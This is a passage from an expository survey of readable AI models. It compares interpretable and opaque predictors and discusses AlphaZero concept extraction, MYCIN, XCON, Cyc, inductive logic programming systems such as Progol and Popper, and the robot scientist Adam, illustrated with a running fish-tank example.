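| RuleFit | if-then rules and simple weights | 0.900 | 133 |
| IAIML-R (Krishnamoorthy's method) | short patterns with weights | 0.900 | 140 |

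The explainable boosting machine matches the opaque methods, and researchers usually classify it as interpretable because a person can plot each variable's effect as a curve. But it has more than 2,000 table entries. The methods with fewer than 150 parts lose about one point of AUC, and even 133 rules are far more than the two conditions in theory A. Some parts are also harder to read than others, since a RuleFit rule typically combines three or four conditions. On three small medical datasets, however, Krishnamoorthy's short models beat all the others by 0.5 to 1 point, as we would expect if brevity helps most when data are scarce.

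*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) shows the trade-off between accuracy and length most clearly. It starts with a model that adds up one curve per variable, which usually predicts less well than XGBoost. The method then lets a curve change under stated conditions, which closes about a third of the gap on a typical dataset. On bicycle rental records, an average of 4.6 such conditional effects closed 62% of the gap, and 9.8 closed 85%.

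Readable models also take work to find. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that the ones designed to produce sparse models took significantly longer to train. An opaque model can help with the search by identifying which variables interact. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), an explainable boosting machine that used interactions found this way outranked XGBoost on a collection of regression problems.

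XGBoost dates from 2016, though, and is no longer the best opaque method. The strongest systems are now tabular foundation models, neural networks that take a whole table of labelled examples as input and predict the missing labels at once. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 99 methods on the TabArena benchmark. A tuned explainable boosting machine had an average rank of 65, and the best method on each dataset had about 16% less error. Compared with current opaque methods, readable models therefore seem to sacrifice more accuracy than Rudin's examples suggest.

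TabAbax trains entirely on artificial tables, which a program generates from randomly chosen causal models. This closely resembles Bengio and colleagues' 2025 plan to train the scientist AI's inference machine on data simulated from theories. TabAbax's success supports their view that a network can learn to approximate Bayesian prediction this way. But it outputs only predictions, not a causal model that a person could read. Because it predicts accurately without a readable theory, accuracy alone gives developers little reason to add one.

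All of this evidence comes from tables whose columns already have names. Rudin says that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, though she expects some forms of interpretability to be possible without losing accuracy. None of these benchmarks tests whether a causal theory made of statements could match a neural network on photographs or proteins.

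### Teaching people what AlphaZero learned

If a network has learned something that nobody can state, researchers can try to extract it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) did this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

They looked for concepts in AlphaZero's latent vectors, defining a concept as a direction in the space of those vectors that distinguishes the line of play AlphaZero chose from worse lines it considered. They kept only concepts that were both teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained another AI on example positions and checked whether it learned to choose the right moves. A concept counted as new if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games.

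Finally, they tested the concepts on four grandmasters. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried different puzzles based on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Together, the four found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards. These numbers are small, and the last player's improvement amounts to a single puzzle. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's solutions, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Still, all four improved, so people can probably learn at least some of what AlphaZero had learned.

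The grandmasters learned from examples, and the researchers deliberately avoided having to put the concepts into words. Sometimes a player could explain a concept afterwards. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which tempted the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the same square. After seeing this, the grandmaster explained that the advanced pawn would become a target for an attack, which is a claim other players can check. For other concepts, the players may have gained only a better intuition, which would help them win games but would not give a scientist AI anything to write in a theory.

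### Programs made of symbols that nobody defined

So far, the readable parts of a theory have been made of words that people already had, but a system could also invent its own vocabulary. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Neural Theorizer, which learns to explain changes without being given any words or programs. It takes pairs of observations, such as an object's position before and after a move, and explains each pair with a short program, which is a sequence of symbols from a fixed set. A neural network carries out each symbol's operation, and training determines what that operation is.

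To test whether a program captured a general rule, Baek and colleagues had the system infer it from one pair and apply it to a new starting point. In a grid world where an object could move up, down, left or right, the system trained on a third of the possible programs of up to three moves. It then got 93% of cases right for unfamiliar combinations of moves and 85% for longer programs of up to eight moves. Networks that represented the whole change as one latent vector scored zero on both. On an arithmetic task, where the operations were multiplying by 2, 3, 5 or 7, the system almost always failed on longer programs unless it could try many candidates, which raised its score to about 70%.

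These programs have the structure that Bengio and colleagues want, with small reusable parts that combine in new ways, and this clearly improved the predictions. But a program might be symbol 17 followed by symbol 4, which people can't understand without knowing what those symbols do. Baek and colleagues could match the symbols to moves because they had designed the grid world and knew it had four moves. They acknowledge that the symbols are not guaranteed to match human concepts or real causes. In a subject that nobody understands yet, researchers would have no list of correct operations to compare the symbols with.

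Preferring short programs does not solve this and can make it worse. In one experiment by Baek and colleagues, the system had 36 symbols available for the four moves. With a mild preference for short programs, it learned a symbol for each basic move. With a stronger preference, it used single symbols for whole combinations of moves, and its accuracy on unfamiliar combinations fell to 16%. The fish-tank owner could similarly shorten theory A by inventing the word "wit" for "warm and lit". "Wit tanks bloom" has one condition instead of two, but readers can't understand it until someone explains "wit".

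## Writing the theories by hand: expert systems and Cyc

People can avoid undefined symbols by writing the theories themselves. From the 1970s, researchers interviewed specialists, turned what they learned into if-then rules and built programs that applied the rules to new cases. These programs, known as expert systems, worked from readable statements decades before anyone proposed a scientist AI, and some performed very well. But people who could read every rule often couldn't tell why a rule was there or what would happen if they changed it.

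The best-known example is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built to help doctors choose antibiotics for serious infections, often before a laboratory had identified the organism responsible. It had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

### How MYCIN used a rule

Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, gives RULE037 as an example. It concerns an organism grown from a patient's sample, and in slightly simplified form it reads:

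If

1. the identity of the organism is not certain, and
2. it is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), and
3. it is rod-shaped, and
4. it is aerobic (it grows in the presence of oxygen),

then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

MYCIN stored the rule as code and used templates to translate it into English, so doctors read a direct translation of what the program ran.

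The program worked backwards from its goal, a method called backward chaining. Each consultation began with a rule that was roughly "If an organism requires therapy, find the best drugs for it." To determine whether any organism did, MYCIN searched for rules with that conclusion and found one under which organisms associated with significant disease require therapy. It then had to check whether this organism was significant. Under another rule, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body probably is. MYCIN had no rule for inferring where the sample came from, so it prompted the doctor to enter the source.

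MYCIN reached RULE037 in the same way when it needed the organism's class, and checked the rule's conditions in order. The staining result is laboratory data, so MYCIN asked the user for it immediately. For matters of judgement, such as whether an earlier drug had worked, it tried its rules first and asked only if they gave no answer.

Each fact and rule carried a certainty factor, a number from −1 (disproved) to 1 (certain), with 0 meaning that the evidence favoured neither side. Suppose the doctor is certain that the organism is gram-negative (1.0), fairly sure that it is rod-shaped (0.8) and less sure that it is aerobic (0.6). MYCIN took the lowest of these numbers as the certainty of all the conditions together, then multiplied it by the rule's own factor:

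0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

If a second rule supported the same conclusion with a certainty of 0.4, MYCIN closed 40% of the remaining gap between 0.48 and 1:

0.48 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.69

This treats the rules as separate pieces of evidence. If both depend on the same laboratory finding, 0.69 is too high. For the same reason, ten websites copying the snail shop's claim shouldn't make it more probable.

The developers didn't intend certainty factors to be probabilities, although they look like them. They had doctors enter their confidence as a whole number from −10 to 10, partly to discourage people from treating it as a probability. Many of the factors in the rules also reflected how important it was to consider a disease when choosing treatment. A doctor who saw *E. coli* listed at 0.4 couldn't tell how much of the number reflected the likelihood of *E. coli* and how much reflected the danger of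 missing it.

### The blinded evaluation

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports a test on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose the cases from hospital records. MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions judged all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one or that one of the prescribers was a program.

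| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases accepted by most evaluators (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Average of five faculty specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
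| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, and ten cases are too few to show that it was better, but it clearly performed at a specialist's level on this task. Disagreement among the evaluators also lowered its score. In one case, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as four of them would have done, but the other four wanted a second drug and rejected its advice.

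The hospital's own doctors also covered every treatable organism, but often by prescribing several drugs. In six cases they gave two or three drugs when one or none would have been enough. MYCIN was more selective. Yu and colleagues attributed its success partly to thoroughness, since a rare disease stayed in the program once someone had entered it.

The test measured the quality of advice based on summaries that people had prepared, not whether patients would recover faster. Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine care.

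### Readable rules without their reasons

A doctor could respond to a question from MYCIN by typing WHY. The program printed the rule it was trying to apply, and each further WHY printed the rule that depended on the previous rule's conclusion. In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether a patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The first WHY showed that the answer would help determine whether his immune system was suppressed. The second showed that this would help determine whether he had received steroids, and the third that steroids would make certain bacteria more likely causes of his meningitis.

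HOW worked in the opposite direction. After the consultation, the doctor could ask how MYCIN had concluded that the patient had not received steroids, and it would name the rule it had used. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues expected doctors to accept a program more readily if it could explain its actions like this. The explanations were readable and also faithful, because they came from the program's record of the rules it had used.

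William Clancey, one of the developers, then tried to use the rules to teach medical students and discovered how much was missing. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 paper, gives as its simplest example a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bones and permanently discolours teeth, but the rule includes neither fact. A doctor who knows the reason might give tetracycline to a child whose infection could be fatal, but MYCIN had no way to recognise such an exception. Clancey says in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he wrote an essay in April 1975, three months after joining the project, about why this rule was so hard to understand.

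The rules also left out the strategy for using them. One rule checks whether a patient is over 17 and then whether the patient is an alcoholic. The order of the two conditions makes no difference in logic, but here it prevents the program from asking about a young child's drinking, and the rule doesn't state that purpose. MYCIN tried competing rules in the order people had entered them, and sometimes that was the only reason it asked one question before another.

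Clancey and a colleague rebuilt the system as NEOMYCIN, which stated its strategy separately in general rules, such as considering common causes before unusual ones. They needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the old rules were for. Physicians, when asked, often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct.

Bengio and colleagues' requirement that a theory give the direct causes of each thing would fill part of this gap, because the theory would have to include the fact that tetracycline discolours teeth. The advice not to prescribe it also depends on a judgement that discoloured teeth are worse than the alternatives, and a causal theory does not contain that judgement.

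### Six thousand rules that kept changing

MYCIN's rules described infections, which change fairly slowly. The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) had a harder time maintaining XCON, originally called R1. The expert system checked customers' orders for missing or incompatible parts and worked out where each component should go. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year.

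University researchers built XCON and delivered it to DEC in 1980 with about 750 rules. A DEC engineer recounts in *R1 And Beyond* (Polit) that the company's staff needed about a year and a lot of help before they could maintain XCON themselves. By then it had 1,000 rules, and it later grew to 2,500. To train people to maintain its expert systems, DEC set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

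*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. XCON still performed well, but it was becoming harder to change, so DEC designed a new rule language and began rewriting the system in it.

The telephone company AT&T, some of whose products changed at similar rates, chose a more restricted language. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, describe a system that kept nearly all product knowledge in one place, as descriptions rather than instructions. The language had no general "or" or "not", which kept inference fast and let the software find many contradictions automatically. They found that these restrictions caused no major problems, and that product experts could easily understand the descriptions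 with a little help. This supports Levesque and Brachman's case for restricted languages, at least for telephone equipment. People still had to keep entering new knowledge as the products changed.

### Cyc and common sense

Expert systems had little knowledge outside their specialities. MYCIN could diagnose *E. coli* infections, but none of its rules stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat thought that programs would remain limited until they had common sense, such as knowing that nobody can be in two places at once. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write this knowledge down by hand. He predicted that once Cyc contained enough knowledge, it would learn the rest by reading and running its own experiments.

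The staff wrote statements, which they called assertions, in a logical language named CycL. With some invented predicates, theory A might look like this:

`(implies (and (isa ?T FishTank) (warm ?T) (lit ?T)) (hasBloom ?T))`

Translating English into such a language forces the writer to settle what a sentence means. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the examples "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother". The sentences have the same form, but their logical versions differ because all Swedes share a king, whereas they don't all share a mother. CycL can also express statements about other statements, such as what one government hopes another believes, which first-order logic cannot do directly.

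Cyc divides its knowledge into microtheories, which are contexts such as a period, a place or someone's beliefs, because no single set of assertions could be true in every context. For example, the king of Sweden changes over time, and standing up to cheer is appropriate at a football match but not in a lecture. Assertions must be consistent within a microtheory but may contradict those in another. "Snails prevent algae" could be true in a microtheory of the shop's claims and false in one about biology. This resembles LawZero's contextualization, but LawZero's system would infer how probable the shop's claim is, whereas in Cyc people would normally decide which microtheory an assertion belonged in.

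In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Douglas Lenat*, Lenat distinguished the problem of getting a machine to draw the right conclusions from the problem of getting it to do so quickly enough. Logic solved the first in principle. To address the second, Cyc's developers added specialised modules to the general inference system, eventually more than a thousand. A module for categories, for example, can check whether a mouse is an animal by following a chain of stored links, without searching through unrelated assertions. Lenat and Marcus write that this lets Cyc reason in real time in a logic more expressive than first-order logic. The modules don't remove the limit that Church and Turing proved, so there must still be valid conclusions that Cyc would fail to find.

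According to *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025), Cyc took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to accumulate about 30 million assertions, an average of about $7 and eight minutes of work per assertion.

The number of assertions is a poor measure of how much knowledge Cyc contains, because one general rule can replace millions of specific ones. It would take about 50 million assertions to record separately that no mouse is a moose, and the same for every other pair among 10,000 kinds of animals, if none of the kinds overlapped. Cyc can instead use one rule that two kinds have no members in common unless one is known to include the other. With this rule, however, missing facts can lead to false conclusions. If nobody had entered that mice are rodents, Cyc would conclude that no mouse is a rodent.

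### Why observers disagree about Cyc

Cyc had paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which doctors could type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation). Cyc was supposed to find suitable patients for clinical studies and show its chain of reasoning for each choice. In Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, credits the project with influential ideas about representing context and reasoning at scale.

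But Cyc never began to educate itself as Lenat had predicted, and Liu judges the project a failure for that reason. Liu also argues that Cyc's known commercial applications used standard methods that companies such as Oracle and IBM also offered, and that Cyc never proved itself on public benchmarks. Lenat's company, Cycorp, kept most of its work private, so outsiders had little chance to test the system.

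Lenat and Marcus instead judge Cyc against 16 abilities that they think a trustworthy AI should have, including explaining its conclusions, giving the source of each piece of knowledge and withdrawing answers when new information arrives. They argue that Cyc's explicit reasoning provides what language models lack. This is largely Lenat's assessment of his own system. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* (Marcus, 2023), the psychologist Gary Marcus describes himself as a junior partner on their paper, which Lenat was anxious to finish before he died.

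Some of their evidence against language models is already out of date. They report that ChatGPT said there was no way to know whether Romeo dies during *Romeo and Juliet*, though it had just said he kills himself at the end. Current models handle such questions easily, and they learned this common sense without anyone writing it down as logic. That undermines Lenat's original reason for building Cyc by hand. There is still a strong case for being able to trace each conclusion to its sources, because a language model that answers correctly may be unable to show where its answer came from.

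Stephen Wolfram, whose company also builds software from curated knowledge, takes a position between these two. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), he agrees with Lenat that useful AI needs extensive built-in knowledge but thinks logic alone is too narrow a way to represent it.

### What a language model could take over

The cost of typing in statements by hand is the easiest problem to solve. Lenat and Marcus suggested that language models could propose assertions for Cyc. In 2025, researchers on the GPTKB project had a language model write an entire knowledge base. They asked it for facts about a subject, then for facts about everything those facts mentioned, and continued until they had about 100 million statements. This cost a tiny fraction of what Cyc did.

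These statements are much simpler than Cyc's. Each one links two things by a relation, as in "Paris is the capital of France", whereas many of Cyc's assertions are general rules. These statements also record a language model's output, so LawZero would have to treat them as communication acts until other evidence confirmed them. The 2025 proposal *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* calls for a new shared collection of carefully checked knowledge, which could contain rules, causal models or even unambiguous English.

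Language models could also reduce the work of maintaining the rules. A model could read DEC's new product specifications every morning and draft the 12 rule changes, but a person or a program would still have to check how each change affected the other 6,000 rules.

A model could add the reasons that MYCIN's rules leave out, but a convincing reason may be wrong even when the rule is right. Clancey's example is that low glucose in spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Medical students remembered this by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists later discredited that explanation, but testing the rule on patients would not have exposed the mistake, because the sign remained useful for diagnosis.

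Exceptions are harder to deal with because any short general statement about the world will have them, whoever writes it. Lenat and Marcus point out that even "every person has a mother who is an older person" must have exceptions, or there would have been infinitely many people. Theory A fails if the owner has just treated the water with algae killer, or if she filled the tank an hour ago. A language model could list hundreds more exceptions, but the rule would become unreadable long before the list was complete. Our 10% allowance for error covers them all without listing any. That works for an average tank, but the forecast for a tank filled an hour ago would still be a 90% chance of algae.

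Sometimes a rule lacks a condition that nobody would think to write. Clancey describes an outbreak of meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area, caused by a fungus that people normally caught only by visiting the San Joaquin Valley. Unusual winds had blown it to the coast. A rule that asked whether the patient had been to the valley would have pointed away from the correct diagnosis. Someone who knew why the rule normally worked could have seen that wind might expose people who had never been there.

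Adding statements can also make inference slower. Suppose three rules could answer each question that arises, and each rule raises one further question. A ten-step argument then has 3¹⁰ possible paths, or about 59,000. If a language model doubles the rules for each question to six, there are 6¹⁰ paths, or about 60 million, which is 1,024 times as many.

One benefit of microtheories is that rules about ships need not slow down questions about fish, if the system can tell that the rules are irrelevant. Cyc's specialised modules also avoid much of the search, and language models that write code could produce more of them. But each module would need checking too, since a mistake in one could make Cyc draw a false conclusion from correct assertions.

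## Learning logical rules from examples

The fish-tank owner came up with theory A without an expert, by looking for a rule that fitted her eight records. A computer can do the same. Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the study of programs that learn logical rules from examples. The computer scientist Stephen Muggleton introduced the field in 1991.

An ILP program takes three inputs:

- background knowledge, meaning facts and rules that the user already accepts, such as "tank 1 is warm"
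- positive examples, which here are the tanks that bloomed
- negative examples, which here are the tanks that did not

It then searches for a set of rules that, together with the background knowledge, entails every positive example and none of the negative ones. *Inverse Entailment and Progol* (Muggleton, 1995) describes this as deduction in reverse. Deduction concludes that a particular swan is white because all swans are white, while induction starts from particular white swans and conjectures that all swans are white. A single black swan would refute that conjecture.

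*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that logic suits an automated scientist because the same language can express existing knowledge, a new hypothesis and its predictions, and a proof can connect each conclusion to its premises.

### Ordering rules from general to specific

The if-then rules that Prolog permits are called Horn clauses, and they have any number of conditions but at most one conclusion. In Prolog, theory A looks like this:

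`bloom(T) :- warm(T), lit(T).`

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". Unlike the English version, this rule also predicts no bloom in tanks 4 to 7, because Prolog treats a statement as false if it can't prove it.

Adding a condition to a rule can only shrink the set of tanks it covers, and adding another rule to a theory can only enlarge it. We can therefore order some theories from general to specific:

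1. Every tank blooms.
2. Lit tanks bloom (theory C).
3. Warm, lit tanks bloom (theory A).
4. Warm, lit, snail-free tanks bloom (theory B).

A single test can rule out many theories. Theory C wrongly covers tank 5, which didn't bloom, so any theory more general than C must cover it too. Theory B misses tank 3, which did bloom, so any theory more specific than B must also miss it.

To use this order, a program needs a mechanical way to compare two rules, usually subsumption. One rule subsumes another if we can rename or fill in its variables so that all its parts appear in the other rule. For example, "T blooms if S drains into T" subsumes "X blooms if Y drains into X and X is warm", because replacing T with X and S with Y makes the first rule part of the second.

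Testing for subsumption is more practical than testing for entailment, because no method can decide for every pair of clauses whether one entails the other. Subsumption is always decidable, although checking it can be slow. It misses some cases where one rule entails another, so a search based on it prunes a little less than it could.

### Restricting the language

The tanks have only three properties, but once rules can mention relations between things, the number of possible theories becomes enormous. *Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) gives a formula for counting them. If we define one relation between two things using ten others, with up to five variables and four conditions per rule, there are about 4 billion possible rules and about 8 billion billion theories made of two rules.

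Many candidate theories differ only in their variable names. Cropper, Cerna and Järvisalo (2025), in *Symmetry Breaking for Inductive Logic Programming*, found a way to skip many of these duplicates, which cut solving time from over an hour to 17 seconds in the best case.

The user also has to restrict the language before the search begins. She can list the predicates allowed in a rule, limit the number of variables and conditions, or assign types so that the program never puts a temperature where a rule needs a tank. Some systems accept only rules that fit a template, such as "P links A to B if Q links A to C and R links C to B".

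These restrictions make the search feasible, but they are also assumptions about the world. If blooms depended on three conditions and the owner allowed only two, the program could never find the correct rule. Someone auditing a learned theory would therefore want to read the restrictions as well as the rules.

### Progol works up from one example

Muggleton's Progol starts from a single positive example and generalises from it. Tank 3, for example, is warm and lit, has snails, and bloomed. Progol first builds the most specific rule that would explain this bloom: "a tank blooms if it is warm and lit and has snails". Every other rule it considers must subsume this one. Each of the three conditions can be kept or dropped, which gives only eight candidates, and theory B is not among them because tank 3 has snails.

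Inverse entailment is the technique for building the starting rule. It begins by assuming, contrary to the record, that tank 3 did not bloom. By ordinary deduction, some warm, lit tank with snails then did not bloom. Negating that statement gives the starting rule, "every warm, lit tank with snails blooms". A computer can therefore do this part of induction by deducing consequences and negating the result.

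Progol chooses the candidate rule with the greatest compression, which is the number of bits saved by writing down the rule instead of the examples it explains. Muggleton shows that the theory with the greatest compression has the highest posterior probability if shorter theories have higher priors, as they do in the scientist AI proposal. After accepting a rule, Progol removes the examples it covers and starts again from one of the remaining examples.

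Compression needs an adjustment if the owner recorded only the tanks that bloomed. "Every tank blooms" would then be the shortest theory and fit perfectly. Muggleton's remedy also penalises a theory for covering too much:

score = 2^(−length in bits) × (1 − share of all tanks covered)^(number of examples)

"Every tank blooms" covers every tank, so its score is zero. If half of all tanks are warm, half are lit, and the two are independent, "lit" covers half of all tanks and "warm and lit" covers a quarter. With 2 bits per condition and three examples, "lit" scores 0.031 and "warm and lit" scores 0.026. With a fourth warm, lit tank in bloom, the scores become 0.016 and 0.020. The more specific theory now scores higher, because four blooming tanks would probably not all have been warm if warmth made no difference.

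### Popper learns from rules that fail

Cropper and Morel's system is named Popper after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that science advances by refuting hypotheses. It repeats three steps:

1. Generate: a constraint solver produces a theory that nothing has ruled out yet, starting with the shortest.
2. Test: Prolog checks the theory against the examples.
3. Constrain: if the theory covers a negative example, Popper rules out all its generalisations. If it misses a positive example, Popper rules out all its specialisations.

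We leave out tank 8 for now. "Lit" covers tanks 5 and 6, which didn't bloom, so it is too general. Popper discards it along with "every tank blooms" and any theory that adds further rules to "lit". "Warm, lit and snail-free" misses tank 3, so it is too specific, and adding another condition could not help. "Warm and lit" classifies all seven tanks correctly.

Popper would eliminate theory B without testing it. Horn clauses have no "not", so we give the program "cool", "unlit" and "snail-free" as separate properties. Popper starts with the six rules that have one condition. "Snail-free" misses tank 3, so every longer rule that includes "snail-free", such as B, misses it too. "Snails" misses tanks 1 and 2, while "cool" and "unlit" miss every bloom. These tests eliminate all but one of the 20 consistent rules with two or three conditions, leaving "warm and lit".

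If the examples contain no mistakes and the permitted language contains a theory that fits them, Popper is guaranteed to return the shortest one. If it finds none, the user knows to change the language or check the examples for mistakes.

### When no rule fits

Once we put tank 8 back, no theory in this language fits all the data, because tank 8 conflicts with tank 3. The original Popper would reject theory A as too general, go through everything else it was allowed to try, and return nothing.

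A wrong entry in the notebook would have the same effect, and scientific data is full of wrong entries. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) therefore adapts the loop to accept some errors and weigh them against a theory's size. The simplest way to do this is to add the number of conditions to the number of errors and choose the lowest total:

| Theory | Conditions | Errors | Total |
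|---|---|---|---|
| A: warm and lit | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B: warm, lit and snail-free | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| C: lit | 1 | 3 | 4 |

A beats B and C, as it did when we calculated posteriors. But a program would also consider theories that the owner didn't propose. "Warm" has one condition and two errors, so it also scores 3. So does the theory that no tank ever blooms, which has no conditions and three errors.

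The ties arise because this score counts an error the same as an extra condition. Our earlier calculation used 2 bits per condition, and with the 10% allowance for error, each error adds about 3.2 bits. A then totals 7.2 bits, "warm" 8.3 and "no tank ever blooms" 9.5, so A has the lowest total. More data would also break the ties. With 80 tanks in the same proportions, A would still have two conditions but ten errors, for a score of 12, while "warm" would score 21 and "no tank ever blooms" 30.

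Setting this exchange rate means choosing priors, and researchers are still improving how they do it. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) assigns explicit prior probabilities to rules and penalises them for covering too much. The method did about as well on noisy data as an earlier one based on description length, and it predicted better when examples were few or nearly all of one kind.

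*World2Rules* (2026) takes another approach to messy data. Its system learns aviation safety rules from reports of violations, adding the data in batches and keeping a batch only if Popper can still find rules that are 100% accurate on that batch and everything accepted before it. This filters out many mistakes made in extracting facts from the reports, but it could also discard evidence against a theory. If we added the tanks one at a time, the program would accept the first seven and reject tank 8, the only one that contradicts theory A, so the owner would get theory A with a perfect record.

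### Recursion and invented predicates

Suppose the owner connects her tanks with pipes and wants to know which tanks water can reach from a given tank. Two rules are enough:

`reaches(S,T) :- drains(S,T).`
`reaches(S,T) :- drains(S,R), reaches(R,T).`

The second rule is recursive because "reaches" appears in both its conclusion and its conditions. Together, the rules handle chains of pipes of any length. Without recursion, she would need a separate rule for each length.

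Progol and similar systems struggle to learn recursive theories because they find one rule at a time, and the recursive rule proves nothing without another rule that ends the chain. Popper tests whole theories, so it can evaluate the two rules together. It normally drops any rule that explains no positive example, but it has to prune more cautiously when theories can be recursive. If all the examples involve chains of two or more pipes, the rule that ends the chain explains none of them alone, even though the recursive theory needs it.

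Predicate invention goes further and adds words to the language. Suppose a program has learned these rules:

- A tank blooms if it is warm, lit and filled with tap water.
- A tank blooms if it is warm, lit and overfed.

Suppose a program has learned two rules, "a tank blooms if it is warm, lit and filled with tap water" and "a tank blooms if it is warm, lit and overfed". It can replace them with "a tank blooms if it is warm, lit and p1", where p1 is a new symbol defined as "filled with tap water or overfed". Muggleton describes an earlier program, Duce, that invented symbols like this whenever doing so made the theory shorter. If twenty other rules also treat tap water and overfeeding alike, p1 will make the theory much shorter.

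A biologist might recognise p1 as "rich in nutrients", a property the owner never measured. In that case the program has found something like a latent variable. The program has only the definition, so it can't supply the usual name and uses the arbitrary "p1" instead. The concept may not even have a name in any human language.

Unlike the Neural Theorizer's undefined symbols, p1 is defined in familiar words. A reader can look up the definition, although that gets tedious if p1 depends on p2 and p2 depends on p3. If p1 had a friendlier name, such as "rich in nutrients", readers would likely assume that it includes a tank with fertiliser, but the definition mentions only tap water and overfeeding.

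People can instead choose the intermediate concepts. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) does this for robots that learn building tasks by watching demonstrations. Searching for one large theory of a task would take far too long, so users give Popper an ordered list of named predicates to learn, such as one that defines a tower. Later rules can use the earlier ones. Every predicate has a name chosen by a person, but users need to know in advance which concepts will matter, and they might not know this in an unfamiliar science.

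### Adam and the yeast genes

*The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland, Oliver and colleagues, 2009) showed that a machine could propose hypotheses in logic and test them in a laboratory. The machine, a robot called Adam, had to find which genes in baker's yeast encoded certain enzymes. Biologists believed that the yeast made these enzymes but hadn't identified the genes.

Adam had a Prolog model of yeast metabolism covering about 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals. It used this model, biological databases and standard software to propose statements of the form "gene G encodes enzyme E". These are specific facts rather than general rules, so Adam was reasoning by abduction, which means looking for a fact that would explain what we already know.

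Adam worked out an experiment from each hypothesis. If gene G encodes the enzyme, then yeast without G should respond differently from normal yeast when certain chemicals are added to its food. Robot arms prepared the samples, and Adam compared the growth curves.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Twelve that had no previous support passed the usual statistical threshold (P < 0.05), eight of them with P values of 0.0005 or less. For another six, King and colleagues found strong evidence in the published literature that Adam's database had left out, which provided an unplanned check on the method. The growth experiments were indirect evidence, so the researchers also purified the proteins from three genes that Adam had linked to one enzyme. All three showed the expected activity.

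King and colleagues call the new knowledge modest, though they think it may have solved a 50-year-old puzzle about that enzyme. People had also supplied the metabolic model and decided what form a hypothesis could take.

Adam's records come close to what an auditor would want. A logical description connects the conclusions to 6.6 million measurements through more than 10,000 units of research, nested ten levels deep. The description takes up 366 megabytes, so hardly anyone will read it in full, and King and colleagues describe their article as the human-friendly summary.

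### Larger searches

Popper's speed still varies greatly from task to task. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) uses background knowledge to remove useless rules before the search starts. On one task, this reduced the average time from 1,087 seconds to 46. But at least seven tasks in the same group took Popper the full hour it was allowed, and preprocessing saved little or no time on any of them.

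Language models can look for rules without searching systematically. *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 20 levels of puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of trains and has to find the rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones. GPT-5 solved 100% of the basic puzzles but only 46% of the hard ones. Models have improved considerably since then, but *ReaComp* (2026) found that they still failed on many of the hardest levels. It used language models' reasoning to build a conventional search program for the puzzles, and that program remained accurate at those levels.

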